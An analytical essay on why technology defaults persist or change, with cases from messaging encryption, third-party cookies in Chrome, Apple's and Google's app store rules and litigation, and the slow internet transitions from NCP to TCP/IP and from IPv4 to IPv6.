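Messaging apps show that some defaults are hard to change, even for the companies that own them. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipient's phones hold the keys to a message, so the company carrying it cannot read it. WhatsApp finished making this the default in April 2016, when it had about a billion users. Facebook Messenger took far longer. Zuckerberg promised the change in March 2019, and Meta began to switch it on for everyone almost five years later, in December 2023. Messenger had kept conversations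 on its own servers so that people could reach them from any device, and its engineers had to rebuild many features that relied on this. Governments, including those of the United States and Britain, also urged Meta to stop the change.

Neither app has reversed it. The encryption that companies have withdrawn since then was optional. Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for cloud storage in February 2025, after the British government reportedly demanded access. In March 2026 Meta said it would remove the option of end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages in May, because very few people had used it. Options that most users never find usually get little use, and a company can then cite the low uptake as a reason to remove them.

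American courts may now have the same effect. Schneier (2026) relays Mike Masnick's account of a case that New Mexico won against Meta. The state used Meta's 2023 decision to encrypt Messenger as evidence, since encryption makes crimes against children harder to investigate, and asked the court for changes that would protect minors from encrypted communications. Masnick fears that companies will stop making improvements that lawyers could later use against them. If he is right, a liability rule meant to correct harmful designs would discourage owners from changing existing ones.

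### How a third-party cookie follows a reader

Chrome's default cookie setting is the hard case. Somebody proposed a better default early and two competitors eventually adopted it, but Chrome, the most widely used browser, still has not.

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website asks the browser to store and send back on the next visit. Netscape, which made the first widely used commercial browser, added cookies in 1994 so that an online shop could remember what a customer had put in the basket. Without cookies or a similar tool, a site cannot tell that two requests come from the same person.

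A web page can also tell the browser to fetch some of its parts from elsewhere, and ads usually come from an advertising network's computers. The network can then set a cookie too, called a third-party cookie because it belongs to a site other than the one in the address bar. Suppose the same network supplies ads to three sites that a reader visits.

| Page the reader opens | What the browser sends the network | What the network has on file afterwards |
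|---|---|---|
| Newspaper article on back pain | A request for an ad. The network replies with the ad and a cookie, "7F3A" | 7F3A read about back pain |
| Shoe shop | A request for an ad, with cookie 7F3A | 7F3A read about back pain and looked at running shoes |
| Travel site | A request for an ad, with cookie 7F3A | The same, and 7F3A wants to fly to Lisbon |

The reader never visited the network's site and may not know that it exists. The network doesn't need a name to choose an ad for 7F3A, but if the reader gives one of these sites an email address, the network can attach a name too. If the browser blocks third-party cookies, the ad still appears, but the network records three unrelated visitors.

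### The rule that browsers ignored

In February 1997 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, issued its first specification for cookies. Lou Montulli, who had invented cookies at Netscape, was one of its two authors. The specification prohibited browsers from accepting or sending cookies in the situation just described. Browsers could let users override this rule only if the option was off by default.

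The engineers warned early, identifying both the fault and the alternative while internet advertising was still a tiny business. It brought in about $267 million in the United States in 1996, compared with about $259 billion in 2024. Collingridge's problem of not knowing the harm until too late therefore does not apply here. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, what followed was third-degree path dependence, at least for users who would rather not be tracked.

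The standard was voluntary, though, and Netscape and Microsoft, whose browsers nearly everyone used, left third-party cookies on by default. Advertising networks had objected to the rule. Both browser makers also ran websites that carried advertising and sold software to other companies that ran such sites. The engineers repeated their advice in a revised standard in 2000 but dropped it in 2011, when a new version left the choice to browser makers.

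By then one browser had taken a different course. The main browsers have differed roughly as their owners' incomes do.

| Browser | Owner's main income | Third-party cookies by default |
|---|---|---|
| Safari | Apple: selling devices | Mostly blocked from its launch in 2003, all blocked from 2020 |
| Firefox | Mozilla: payments from search engines | Known trackers blocked from 2019, the rest confined to the site that set them off from 2022 |
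| Chrome | Google: advertising | Allowed |

Mozilla planned to block many of these cookies in 2013 but shelved the idea after advertisers protested. In 2012 Google paid a $22.5 million penalty to the Federal Trade Commission for placing advertising cookies in Safari after telling users that the browser's default settings would block them. Google would have had less reason to get around the default if Safari's users had often changed it themselves.

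In January 2020 Google announced that Chrome, which handles roughly two-thirds of the world's web browsing, would stop supporting third-party cookies within two years. Google planned to replace them with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of tools that let advertisers target ads at groups of people without tracking individuals. It postponed the date in 2021, 2022 and April 2024, by which time it had switched the cookies off for a trial group of 1% of users. In July 2024 it said it would keep the cookies and ask users whether to allow them. In April 2025 it dropped the plan to ask users and left the existing controls in Chrome's settings. That October it retired most of the replacement tools.

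Google's decision not to ask Chrome users about third-party cookies may have mattered more than its decision not to ban them. Most people refused tracking when Apple asked them directly, so a similar prompt in Chrome could have ended much of this tracking without a ban.

### Lock-in or advertising revenue?

Websites would have lost money, but researchers disagree widely about how much. Kraft and colleagues list three studies of how much advertising revenue falls when a user's cookies are unavailable, with estimates of 4%, 20–30% and 52%. A site that earns two-thirds of its advertising income from Chrome users would therefore lose between 3% and 35% of its total advertising income.

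Even the high figure may overstate the effect of a general ban. These studies compare users with and without cookies while advertisers can choose between them, so some of the difference is money that moved to the trackable users. If nobody on the web were trackable, advertisers would have to buy ads shown to untrackable users or spend their money elsewhere. Some of the money would go elsewhere, much of it to Google and Meta, which know a great deal about people logged in to their services.

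That possibility complicates the explanation that Google kept the cookies because it sells advertising. Google makes most of its advertising revenue on its own pages, especially beside search results, where it doesn't need third-party cookies, while its smaller rivals depend on them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in January 2021 for this reason. In February 2022 it accepted a binding promise from Google not to remove the cookies until the authority was satisfied about competition. Advertising companies and publishers complained that the replacement tools worked badly and would make them more dependent on Google.

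The reasons for not following the standard therefore changed over time. From 1997 until about 2019, the reason was almost entirely advertising revenue. Each browser maker could have followed the standard with a software update, and Safari did so from its first day without any sign that the web stopped working for its users. Netscape, Microsoft and later Google had an interest in not following it. Their settings persisted but were not locked in, and a law requiring the 1997 default would have worked at any point in this period.

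After 2020 there was some lock-in in the full sense. Google said it wanted to change the default in Chrome, the largest browser, but it could not do so on its own terms because thousands of firms had built their business on the old design and a regulator was protecting them from Google. Safari and Firefox had been able to change partly because they were small. Publishers could tolerate losing the ability to track a minority of their readers while they could still track the rest through Chrome.

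It is hard to say how strong that lock-in was, because Google had its own reasons to welcome the plan's failure. Apple's prompt is the best available comparison. It removed tracking from most American iPhone traffic in one step, despite protests from similar companies, and the supply of apps recovered within weeks. Competition authorities intervened afterwards, when they could change the prompt's wording but did not restore the old default. In Chrome's case, the authority intervened before the change, and the cookies stayed.

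## App store rules: what courts and regulators could change

Apple could impose its tracking prompt on every app maker because iPhone owners in most countries can get apps only from Apple's App Store, a rule that dates from 2008. Social networks replaced their early feeds and privacy defaults as they grew, but the App Store's main terms hardly changed for twelve years, so they are better candidates for lock-in.

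### The terms of 2008

Apple's original rule against outside software on the iPhone lasted less than four months. When the phone went on sale in June 2007, it ran only Apple's own apps. Developers broke its protections to install theirs, Apple's executives argued over whether to allow outside apps, and in October the company said it would allow them.

Apple (2008) announced the terms the following March, when it had sold only about four million iPhones. Developers would set their own prices and keep 70% of sales. Apple would approve every app, pay the credit card and hosting costs, and run the only store. Steve Jobs, then Apple's chief executive, compared the split to the one record labels received on iTunes, according to the trade publication RCR Wireless.

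Apple added in-app purchases in 2009. By 2011 it required apps that sold digital goods to use its own payment system for those sales, and barred them from linking to outside shops. Lawyers call the ban on links an anti-steering rule because it stops developers from steering customers to lower prices elsewhere.

Few developers objected to the 30% commission in 2008, so regulators would have had little reason to change it. Daring Fireball's *From the DF Archive* (2021) reprints what John Gruber wrote on the day of the announcement. He thought the commission was steep but expected high sales to make up for it, and one developer called the remaining 70% "livable". Gruber later admitted that he had not foreseen how free apps would distort the market for paid ones.

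The single store is different because a working alternative appeared within months. Google's Android phones, which went on sale in October 2008, let owners install software from outside Google's store.

### Why developers stayed

A gatekeeper is a company that controls how other businesses reach users. If a developer keeps $70 of every $100 in digital goods it sells through the app store, it would keep about $97 after card costs by selling directly. It would earn more by leaving the store only if it kept customers who account for at least 72% of its sales. Before 2024, iPhone owners could buy from a developer's website but could not install its app from outside the App Store.

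Users have little reason to move either. An app bought for an iPhone does not run on an Android phone, and few people would replace an expensive phone to keep one app. If the largest developers left together, Apple would probably have to make concessions, but a developer that leaves alone loses its iPhone income to competitors that stay. Developers and users are therefore locked in, although Apple could change the terms at any time.

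Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, challenged Apple's App Store rules in 2020. Its chief executive, Tim Sweeney, asked Apple to allow other payment systems and a rival store, and an Apple lawyer replied that the company had never allowed either. On 13 August Epic switched on hidden code that let players pay it directly. Apple removed *Fortnite* within hours, Epic sued the same day, and the game stayed off the American App Store until May 2025. Epic could risk this because iPhones had brought in only about 7% of the game's revenue. Sweeney admitted at the trial that he would have accepted a deal for Epic alone, which suggests that a gatekeeper can break up resistance by offering better terms to the few developers it most needs to keep.

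### Epic's case against Apple

In September 2021, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers largely sided with Apple on antitrust law but found that the anti-steering rule broke California's unfair competition law, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. She ordered Apple to let developers include buttons and links to other ways of paying.

The order did not mention commissions. When it took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals had failed, Apple allowed the links but charged a 27% commission on anything a customer bought within seven days of tapping one. It also showed customers a full-screen warning before they left the app. By May 2024, only 34 of roughly 136,000 developers had applied to use the links.

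On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers found Apple in wilful contempt and barred it from charging any commission on linked purchases. According to her ruling, Phil Schiller, who ran the App Store, had urged Apple to comply with the order, but the chief executive, Tim Cook, sided with the finance team. This account is unusually direct evidence for the incentive view. After nearly five years of litigation, Apple rewrote its American guidelines within a day of the ruling.

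Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) covers what happened next. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the contempt finding but thought a permanent ban on fees went too far. It said Apple could charge for costs "genuinely and reasonably necessary" to support the links, once the lower court had approved a rate. In August 2026 Apple proposed 15% for most larger developers and 5% for small ones, but Epic says Apple's own figures support a rate of zero. The judge has not yet set a rate, so linked purchases in the United States remain free of commission.

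The Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear Apple's appeal, with argument due on 11 January 2027. It will decide whether a judge can hold a company in contempt over conduct that an order's text does not mention. In Law360's *Apple Urges High Court To Nix App Store Contempt Order*, Apple argues that it should not be punished for violating the "spirit" of an injunction. If Apple wins, it will still have to allow links, but it will have more freedom to charge for them and could bring back the 27% fee.

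### Laws in Asia, Europe and Brazil

South Korea passed the first law against compulsory in-app payment systems in August 2021. Apple responded by letting developers there use other payment systems but charging them a 26% commission. This discount of four percentage points barely covers the cost of processing cards.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act goes further, letting the European Commission designate large platforms as gatekeepers and requiring them to admit rival stores and payment systems. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026) describes Apple meeting each demand with new terms that helped it keep its position. In January 2024 Apple announced that it would allow other stores, but developers who took up the new options would have to pay €0.50 for each first annual installation beyond one million. Under those terms, the developer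 of an app with 3 million installations and annual sales of €500,000 would have owed €1 million.

In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million, about half a day of its worldwide revenue, for restricting what developers could tell customers about other offers. Apple relaxed its rules on links and introduced more complicated fees. In July 2026 it lost a court challenge (Euronews, *Apple loses challenge over EU app store rules*, 2026). The following month Apple (2026) announced terms that it said resolved its disagreements with the Commission. The new terms, which took effect on 1 October, replaced the charge per installation with a 5% commission on digital sales in apps from outside the App Store.

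Japan's Mobile Software Competition Act led to similar changes in December 2025. Apple (2025) allowed other stores and payment methods there, with its own payment system always shown alongside. In Brazil, Apple reached a settlement with the competition authority, CADE (2026), which had investigated Apple's payment and anti-steering rules. Rival stores became possible there in June 2026, but the agreement lasts only three years and does not require Apple to allow installation from websites. Truth on the Market's *Apple in Brazil* (2026) reports a dispute over whether the case was urgent enough for interim measures, given that Apple's rules had stood since 2008, so a rule's age can become a reason to leave it in place longer.

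Britain has mostly dealt with charges already paid. In October 2025 its Competition Appeal Tribunal found that Apple had overcharged, exposing it to damages of up to £1.5 billion. Apple said it would appeal. In August 2026 Google agreed to pay £260 million to settle a similar claim over its own store. That claim had sought more than £1 billion, according to Blake (2026) in *Google Will Pay UK Developers £260 Million Over Play Store Fees*. Such compensation does not change the rules, but a large enough award makes keeping them less profitable.

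Apple cut its standard App Store commission in China without a court order. Caixin's *Apple to Cut App Store Commissions in China Amid Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 30% to 25% in March 2026, amid antitrust pressure around the world.

The table shows where Apple's five rules stood in early December 2026.

| Rule | Where it still applied | Where it had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 30% commission | Larger developers in the United States and most other countries | 26% in the EU and Japan, 25% in China, and 15% or less for most small developers |
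| Compulsory use of Apple's payment system | Most countries. American apps may add a link but must still offer Apple's system | Developers can replace it in the EU and South Korea, and offer other methods in Japan and Brazil |
| Ban on links to cheaper prices | Most countries | United States, EU, Japan, Brazil |
| Review before publication | Everywhere | A lighter check for apps from outside the App Store |
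| Single store | United States and most other countries | EU since 2024, Japan since 2025, Brazil since 2026 |

The changes to the first three rules and the last one are partial reversals. App review remains in place everywhere, and no court or regulator has tried to abolish it.

### What Apple takes from a $10 sale

Apple's original 30% included the cost of processing the card, which a developer that takes payment itself has to cover separately. For that cost, the table uses a common American price of 2.9% plus 30 cents, or $0.59 on a $10 sale. It excludes sales taxes and uses the standard rates for larger developers except where it lists the small business rate.

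| Terms | Apple's fee | Card cost | Developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008: paid app | $3.00 | none | $7.00 |
| 2021: small business rate | $1.50 | none | $8.50 |
| South Korea, 2022: developer's own payment system | $2.60 | $0.59 | $6.81 |
| United States, 2024: link to a website | $2.70 | $0.59 | $6.71 |
| United States, since May 2025: link to a website | none | $0.59 | $9.41 |
| United States, proposed by Apple in 2026: link to a website | $1.50 | $0.59 | $7.91 |
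| Japan, since December 2025: Apple's payment system | $2.60 | none | $7.40 |
| Japan, since December 2025: developer's own payment system | $2.10 | $0.59 | $7.31 |
| China, since March 2026: Apple's payment system | $2.50 | none | $7.50 |
| EU, since October 2026: Apple's payment system | $2.60 | none | $7.40 |
| EU, since October 2026: developer's own payment system | $2.00 | $0.59 | $7.41 |
| EU, since October 2026: link to a website | $1.50 | $0.59 | $7.91 |
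| EU, since October 2026: app from another store | $0.50 | $0.59 | $8.91 |

In South Korea and in the United States in 2024, Apple restored the old charge under another name. Developers who used the new options kept less than those who didn't, which helps explain why hardly anyone applied. The EU's 2026 terms are better for developers. A larger developer gains 40 cents without doing anything and another 51 cents by sending customers to a website, but only one cent by replacing Apple's payment system inside the app. The true gain is probably somewhat larger, because card processing is often cheaper in Europe than the table assumes and the fixed 30 cents matters less on bigger sales.

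Smaller developers gain less from the new options. On a $10 sale in the EU, they pay 15% and keep $8.50 if they use Apple's payment system, or pay 10% plus the card cost and keep $8.41 if they use their own.

Apple's first broad cut to its commission was the small business rate, which it announced in November 2020, three months after Epic sued. In January 2021 the commission fell to 15% for developers earning up to $1 million a year from the store. About 98% of the developers who paid commission qualified, but by one estimate they produced only about 5% of the store's revenue, so Apple gave up very little income while lowering the rate for nearly all its potential critics.

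### Did lower fees reach developers and prices?

Within days of the American fee disappearing, Spotify was showing customers its prices and linking to its website, and Amazon's Kindle app had a button for buying books. Alternative stores in Europe have had a harder time. MacPaw, a software company, closed its Setapp store for iPhones in February 2026, blaming Apple's complicated and changing terms. Xinhua quotes the head of Aptoide, a rival store, who called Apple's latest terms one of the most significant updates since the Act came into force, and a campaigner who argued that the 5% commission still gives Apple a major advantage. In *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, the software developer and blogger Tsai (2026) liked the simpler and slightly lower fees but thought the EU "got tricked or surrendered".

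Shoppers have benefited less so far. An Apple-funded study by the consultancy Analysis Group looked at EU apps whose developers had moved to lower commissions, and found that about nine in ten products cost the same as before or more. Apple had an interest in this result, and the study covered only a few months, but the finding fits what economists would expect for goods that cost almost nothing to copy.

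Suppose a game can sell 100 items at $10 each or 120 at $8. Total sales are $1,000 at the higher price and $960 at the lower one. With a 30% commission the developer keeps $700 or $672, and with a 15% commission it keeps $850 or $816. The higher price earns the developer more in both cases, so a lower commission raises its income without giving it a reason to cut the price.

The result changes when the seller incurs a cost on each sale. Spotify pays royalties on its subscriptions, and for a time it charged $12.99 a month through the App Store and $9.99 on its website. Apple's anti-steering rule barred Spotify from mentioning the difference in the app. Letting such services link to their websites can save customers money immediately, even if the commission stays the same.

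### Android

Google made the opposite early choice from Apple, letting Android owners install apps from anywhere after they changed a setting and passed some warnings. Most owners never did, and Google also charged 30%. Android's openness did little to create competition, partly because Google worked against it. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that Google discouraged phone makers from promoting or preinstalling other stores and tried to hide this.

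Epic sued Google on the same day it sued Apple, and in December 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly. Google argued on appeal that Apple's victory should have stopped Epic from defining the market differently. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025) and upheld the order against Google. Apple, which had openly kept rivals out from the beginning, largely won, while Google lost after letting rivals in and then holding them back with private deals.

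Judge James Donato's October 2024 order requires the Google Play app store to carry rival stores in the United States and share its catalogue of apps with them. Epic and Google tried to replace the order with a settlement in late 2025, soon after agreeing an $800 million partnership. *Android's biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026) explains that the settlement would have let Google avoid hosting its rivals. Nancy Rose, an MIT economist who analysed the deal for the court, doubted that it would help competitors overcome their "long-standing network-effect disadvantage" soon enough. Few developers offer apps in a store with few users, and the lack of apps keeps users away. The two companies withdrew the settlement in July 2026.

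Google began admitting rival stores on 22 July, charging each a yearly review fee of $5,000. Apps appear in those stores unless their developers opt out. This remedy addresses the lock-in directly, because a new store can start with a full catalogue instead of persuading developers one at a time. It may still fail if most large developers opt out, as Gruber expects.

Google's fees have fallen too. *Google will open the Play Store to outside billing on June 30* (Moon, 2026) reports that developers in the United States, Britain and Europe can now offer other payment systems. For newly installed apps in these regions, Google's standard fee is 20%, plus 5% if the developer uses Google's payment system. A developer using that system pays Google $2.50 on a $10 sale.

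Meanwhile, Google is narrowing the freedom that set Android apart. Since 30 September 2026, apps at participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand have had to come from developers who have verified their identity with Google. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that the rule will start to apply worldwide in January 2027 and extend over several months to apps from any source. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without showing government ID.

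Owners will still be able to install unregistered apps, but they will first have to find a setting meant for developers, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours (Simons, 2026, *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January*). They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely. People with a computer can also install them with a developer tool called ADB.

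Users can still install unregistered apps by following the steps above, so the campaign Keep Android Open is wrong to say that Google will block every such app "with no opt-out". But the change is still restrictive, because most ordinary users will keep the default, and developers who avoid Google's store will need Google's approval to reach them. Google says registered apps already make up more than 99% of installations. Most installations are of popular apps, so that figure is a poor guide to how many small developers will be left out.

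Google is making this change to an eighteen-year-old rule on phones running Android 7.0 or later, which are nearly all of the billions in use. Like Facebook's early privacy default, Android's early choice to be open turned out not to be permanent.

### The security and investment case

Both companies say their rules protect users. Apple reviews every app before publication, and it warned in its Japanese announcement that rival stores and payment systems open new routes for malware and fraud. In the 2021 case the judge accepted security as a legitimate reason for limiting how people install apps. Apple's experience with the Mac, which has always allowed outside software, gives the argument some support. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, said at the trial that the Mac had more malware than Apple found acceptable.

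Security is a reason for some kind of review, but review does not require a single store. In the EU and Japan, Apple checks apps from other stores through Notarization, a mix of automated scans and human review. It looks for malware but covers less than the full App Store review, so some scams may get through. Security is a weaker reason for requiring apps to use Apple's payment system, since Apple has long allowed people to pay for taxis and groceries with their own cards inside iPhone apps. Security also cannot justify stopping an app from mentioning a lower price elsewhere.

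Google's main evidence, in *Android developer verification* (2026), is that it found over 90 times more malware from outside sources than on Google Play. This comparison combines careful independent stores with websites that exist to spread malware, and it does not measure how much malware an identity check would stop. Criminals can use stolen identities to pass the check. The 24-hour wait is better targeted, because many scams depend on a caller who keeps the victim on the phone until the app is installed. Fraud figures from the four countries where verification began would be a fairer test of the policy than the 90-fold ratio.

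Apple also argues that the commission pays for its investment. In the early years Apple spent heavily on tools that made apps easier to write, and Epic offered no evidence to the contrary at trial. Free apps pay no commission, so sales of digital goods help cover the cost of hosting them. A charge per installation would spread that cost more evenly, but as the European version shows, it can easily ruin an app with many users and little income.

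The size of the commission is harder to defend. Apple charged the same 30% when it had sold four million phones as when more than a billion were in use, although the cost of developing tools does not rise in proportion to the number of users. An expert witness for Epic estimated the App Store's 2019 operating margin at about 78%, which Apple disputed. In 2025, the British tribunal found that a fair commission would have been 17.5% for distributing an app and 10% for handling purchases inside one.

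## Internet protocols: changing a system that no one owns

Google can change an eighteen-year-old rule for billions of phones because it controls how Android works. No one has that control over the internet, where tens of thousands of separately run networks exchange data by following the same protocols, so early choices should be most likely to become locked in there. The lock-in view holds that changing such a system would take a date set for everyone, while the incentive view holds that each network would have to gain from the change.

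### Two changes on a young network

The ARPANET, the American research network that grew into the internet, ran at first on a protocol called NCP. According to the Internet Society (2016), NCP was replaced because it allowed only 256 addresses, which engineers could see would hold back growth. The new protocols, TCP/IP, could not exchange data with NCP directly. In *NCP/TCP transition plan*, Postel (1981) therefore told every organisation with a computer on the network to start installing TCP/IP by 1 January 1982 and finish by 1 January 1983. During that year, some computers would run both protocols, and a few would relay messages between the two groups.

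Bärwolff (2009), in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition*, inferred from progress reports that the ARPANET's switch from NCP to TCP/IP ran from early 1982 to mid-1983, and that 1 January 1983, often described as a flag day on which everyone switched at once, was a deadline. Some organisations asked for more time. According to Bortzmeyer, a French network engineer, ARPA, which funded the network, cut off NCP anyway. It could do so because all traffic passed through the network's own switches. BTW Media's *The flag day that changed authority governance after TCP/IP cutover* reports that the switches rejected NCP messages, except from computers with a temporary exemption.

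Handley (2006), in *Why the Internet only just works*, says about 400 computers were involved and thinks this was probably the last time such a switch was possible. Even then, a December 1981 *Computerworld* article cited by Bortzmeyer described fears of massive disruption, because users had come to depend on the network for their work.

Ten years later, engineers changed how the internet divided up its addresses. An address in IPv4, the protocol they used, has 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion addresses. One part of the address identifies a network and the rest identifies a machine on it. Originally the split could come in only three places, so an organisation received a block of 16.8 million, 65,536 or 256 addresses. An organisation with 2,000 computers could take a medium block and waste 97% of it, or take eight small blocks, each of which needed its own entry in the tables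 that routers use to direct traffic. Most such organisations preferred a medium block, and medium blocks were running out.

From 1993 the split between the network and host parts of an address could come anywhere. An organisation that needed 2,048 addresses could have them in a single block, with one entry in the routing tables. In principle the change affected every computer and router on the internet, which by then linked well over a million machines. Handley gives two reasons why it was not too painful. The new scheme worked with the old one, so ordinary computers could wait for their next software upgrade. Most of the main routers also came from one company, Cisco, and handled traffic in software that their operators could update.

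Compatibility had also determined an earlier choice. In the mid-1980s, parts of the internet clogged because computers kept resending data unnecessarily. Handley thinks the best cure might have been a new layer of software to control congestion for all traffic. Engineers instead changed how TCP reacts to lost data, because each computer could adopt that change by itself.

### Why IPv4 and IPv6 cannot talk to each other

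The new blocks postponed the shortage of addresses but could not prevent it. As with cookies, engineers identified both the problem and a remedy early. Huston (2026), in *IP Addresses Through 2025*, recalls that a study by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) from around 1992 gave a range for the future number of connected devices, and today's number falls within it. The IETF published a successor protocol, IPv6, in 1995. *The IPv6 transition* (2024), by APNIC, which allocates internet addresses in Asia and the Pacific, dates the first complete IPv6 specification to December 1998. IPv6 addresses have 128 binary digits, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion addresses.

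Data travels across the internet in packets, and each IPv4 packet has 32 bits of space for the sender's address and 32 for the recipient's. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long and do not fit in that space, so a computer that supports only IPv4 cannot contact or reply to one that has only an IPv6 address. Routers along the way that were built only for IPv4 cannot read IPv6 packets either.

Critics of IPv6 thought its designers should have made it compatible with IPv4. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) reports that early efforts to find a protocol that could absorb IPv4 unchanged produced nothing workable. It is hard to see how such a protocol could have worked, because an old computer needs new software before it can use a longer address, and compatibility was supposed to make new software unnecessary.

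A network that adopts IPv6 has to keep IPv4 running, or translate between the two, until nearly everyone its customers want to reach has also moved. For years, early adopters paid for two systems and gained almost nothing. Their situation was similar to that of drivers on Arthur's island, where driving on the left is useless until most other drivers do it.

### How address sharing removed the urgency

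Meanwhile, households and offices reduced the number of addresses they needed by using network address translation (NAT). Each device in a home has a private address that works only on the home network, and the router shares one public address among all the devices. The router keeps their traffic apart using the port numbers that computers attach to each connection, so a laptop and a phone can open the same website at the same time.

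| Device | Private address and port | What the website sees |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 192.168.0.2, port 5000 | 203.0.113.7, port 40001 |
| Phone | 192.168.0.3, port 5000 | 203.0.113.7, port 40002 |

The router stores the table. When a reply comes back to port 40002, the router replaces the address with the phone's and passes the reply on. Neither the website nor the phone needs new software.

One public address has 65,536 ports. If an internet provider reserves 1,000 for each household, about 65 households can share a single address. Many providers now share addresses this way, using their own large NAT machines.

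Handley wrote in 2006 that NAT spread mainly because of pricing, rather than the address shortage usually blamed. Providers charged extra for additional addresses, although these cost them almost nothing, and customers used NAT to avoid the charge. By the time the central pool of unused IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, most homes were already sharing one address among their devices.

NAT causes problems mostly for people other than the network operators who would have to pay for IPv6. A device behind NAT can start a connection, but outside devices cannot easily start one to it. Handley describes how the internet telephone service Skype had to work out how each router had altered the addresses, and sometimes had to relay a call through a third user's computer. Software developers pay for such workarounds, and users put up with the delay. Companies that own old IPv4 blocks also have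 a reason to prefer the address shortage, because they can sell addresses for tens of dollars each.

In 2005 the White House told US federal agencies to make their main networks capable of carrying IPv6 by June 2008. Most agencies met the deadline by sending test packets, but few went on to use the protocol. Unlike ARPA, the White House did not turn off the old protocol.

### How far IPv6 has spread

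IPv6 use began to grow in June 2012, when a few large companies, such as Google, Facebook and Yahoo, turned it on permanently together with thousands of other websites. CircleID's *Google's IPv6 Stats Hit 12% on Fourth Anniversary of World IPv6 Launch* (2016) puts the share of Google's users who connected over IPv6 at under 1% that month and 12% four years later. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* (2026) reports that the share briefly reached 50% on 28 March 2026.

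Other measurements are lower. APNIC, which tests users' connections through online advertisements and weights the results by each country's number of internet users, measured 42% in April 2026. TechnologyChecker's *Web Traffic Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) uses data from Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Between July and September, 29.5% of requests to those sites used IPv6, down from 31.3% a year earlier.

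The fall probably does not mean that people are abandoning IPv6. Cloudflare's figure includes automated programs, or bots, whose share of requests rose from 30.1% to 35.5%. If every bot used IPv4, the share of human requests using IPv6 would have been:

- 2025: 31.3 ÷ 69.9 = 45%
- 2026: 29.5 ÷ 64.5 = 46%

Some bots use IPv6, so the true figures for humans are lower, but an increase in bots could account for the whole decline. In late 2026, roughly 40% to 50% of people can use IPv6, and it carries about 30% of web requests. The IPv6 share measured by Google has grown by just under four percentage points a year since 2016. At that rate it would reach 90% in 2036, 38 years after the complete IPv6 specification.

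National differences in IPv6 adoption show which providers gain from moving to it. Brazil reached 60% of internet users in October 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that 67% of requests from India use IPv6. APNIC explains that older providers wanted to get the most from what they had spent on IPv4, while newer ones, such as the Indian mobile network Reliance Jio, found it cheaper to build on IPv6 from the start.

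An invented example shows how this works. Suppose NAT machines cost a provider $1 a year for each customer if they have to handle all the customer's traffic. Running IPv6 as well costs 40 cents, but traffic to websites that offer IPv6 no longer goes through the NAT machines. Then:

- yearly gain per customer = (share of traffic going to IPv6 sites) × $1.00 − $0.40

The provider gains from adopting IPv6 once more than 40% of its customers' traffic goes to sites that support it. In 2011 hardly any traffic did. Once Google and Facebook had adopted IPv6, a provider could pass the threshold without waiting for small sites. An older provider with plenty of spare addresses needs no NAT machines, so it gains nothing however many sites adopt IPv6.

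Both views are therefore partly right about IPv6. There was a threshold, as the lock-in view predicts, but the whole world did not have to cross it at once. A few companies with heavy traffic changed the incentives for everyone else, who then adopted IPv6 or didn't, depending on their own costs.

Large AI clusters have created a new reason to move to IPv6. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Google adds single-stack IPv6 to Kubernetes Engine* that they can use up the private IPv4 addresses available to them before they run short of computing capacity or power. If a cluster reserves 256 addresses for each machine, a common setting, the largest private block, which has 16.8 million addresses, runs out at 65,536 machines.

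IPv4 comes closer to full lock-in than any feed, default or store rule. A better alternative, IPv6, existed, but its supporters could not get enough parties to move, and no one was keeping the old design for a large profit. It is less clear how much harm this did. NAT averted the predicted crisis but created permanent inconveniences, which most providers apparently found cheaper to live with than moving to IPv6.

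### How equipment along the way freezes a protocol

As an unintended side effect, NAT contributed to protocol ossification, in which a protocol becomes hard to change because equipment along the network assumes its present form. A protocol's designers usually assume that only the two computers at the ends of a connection will read most of what is in a packet. But NAT routers, firewalls and filters, which engineers call middleboxes, read it too, and their makers design them for the protocols that exist at the time.

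Handley describes the circle that keeps a new protocol out:

1. A middlebox that does not recognise the protocol discards its packets, so some connections fail.
2. Application developers avoid a protocol that fails for some of their users.
3. Makers of operating systems do not add a protocol that developers are not asking for.
4. Makers of middleboxes do not support a protocol that operating systems lack, so the packets keep failing.

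Home routers make the problem worse because their owners almost never update them. Handley concluded that a new protocol for managing connections, as TCP does, would take at least a decade to become widespread, if it ever did. SCTP, an alternative to TCP standardised in 2000, had run into this problem. A protocol's built-in ways of adding features can also become unusable. IPv4 packets have a field for optional features, but fast routers came to handle ordinary packets in special hardware and packets with options in slower software. This gave operators good reason to block packets with options, so in practice IPv4 lost the feature meant to let it be extended.

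In 2017 ossification nearly stopped an update to TLS, the protocol that encrypts web connections. A browser opens a TLS connection by sending the highest version it supports, and a server that supports only an older version is supposed to reply with that one. When Google began testing TLS 1.3 in Chrome, some middleboxes cut the connection as soon as they detected something unfamiliar. Chromebook laptops in Maryland schools that used one filtering product lost internet access, and Google temporarily turned the new version off.

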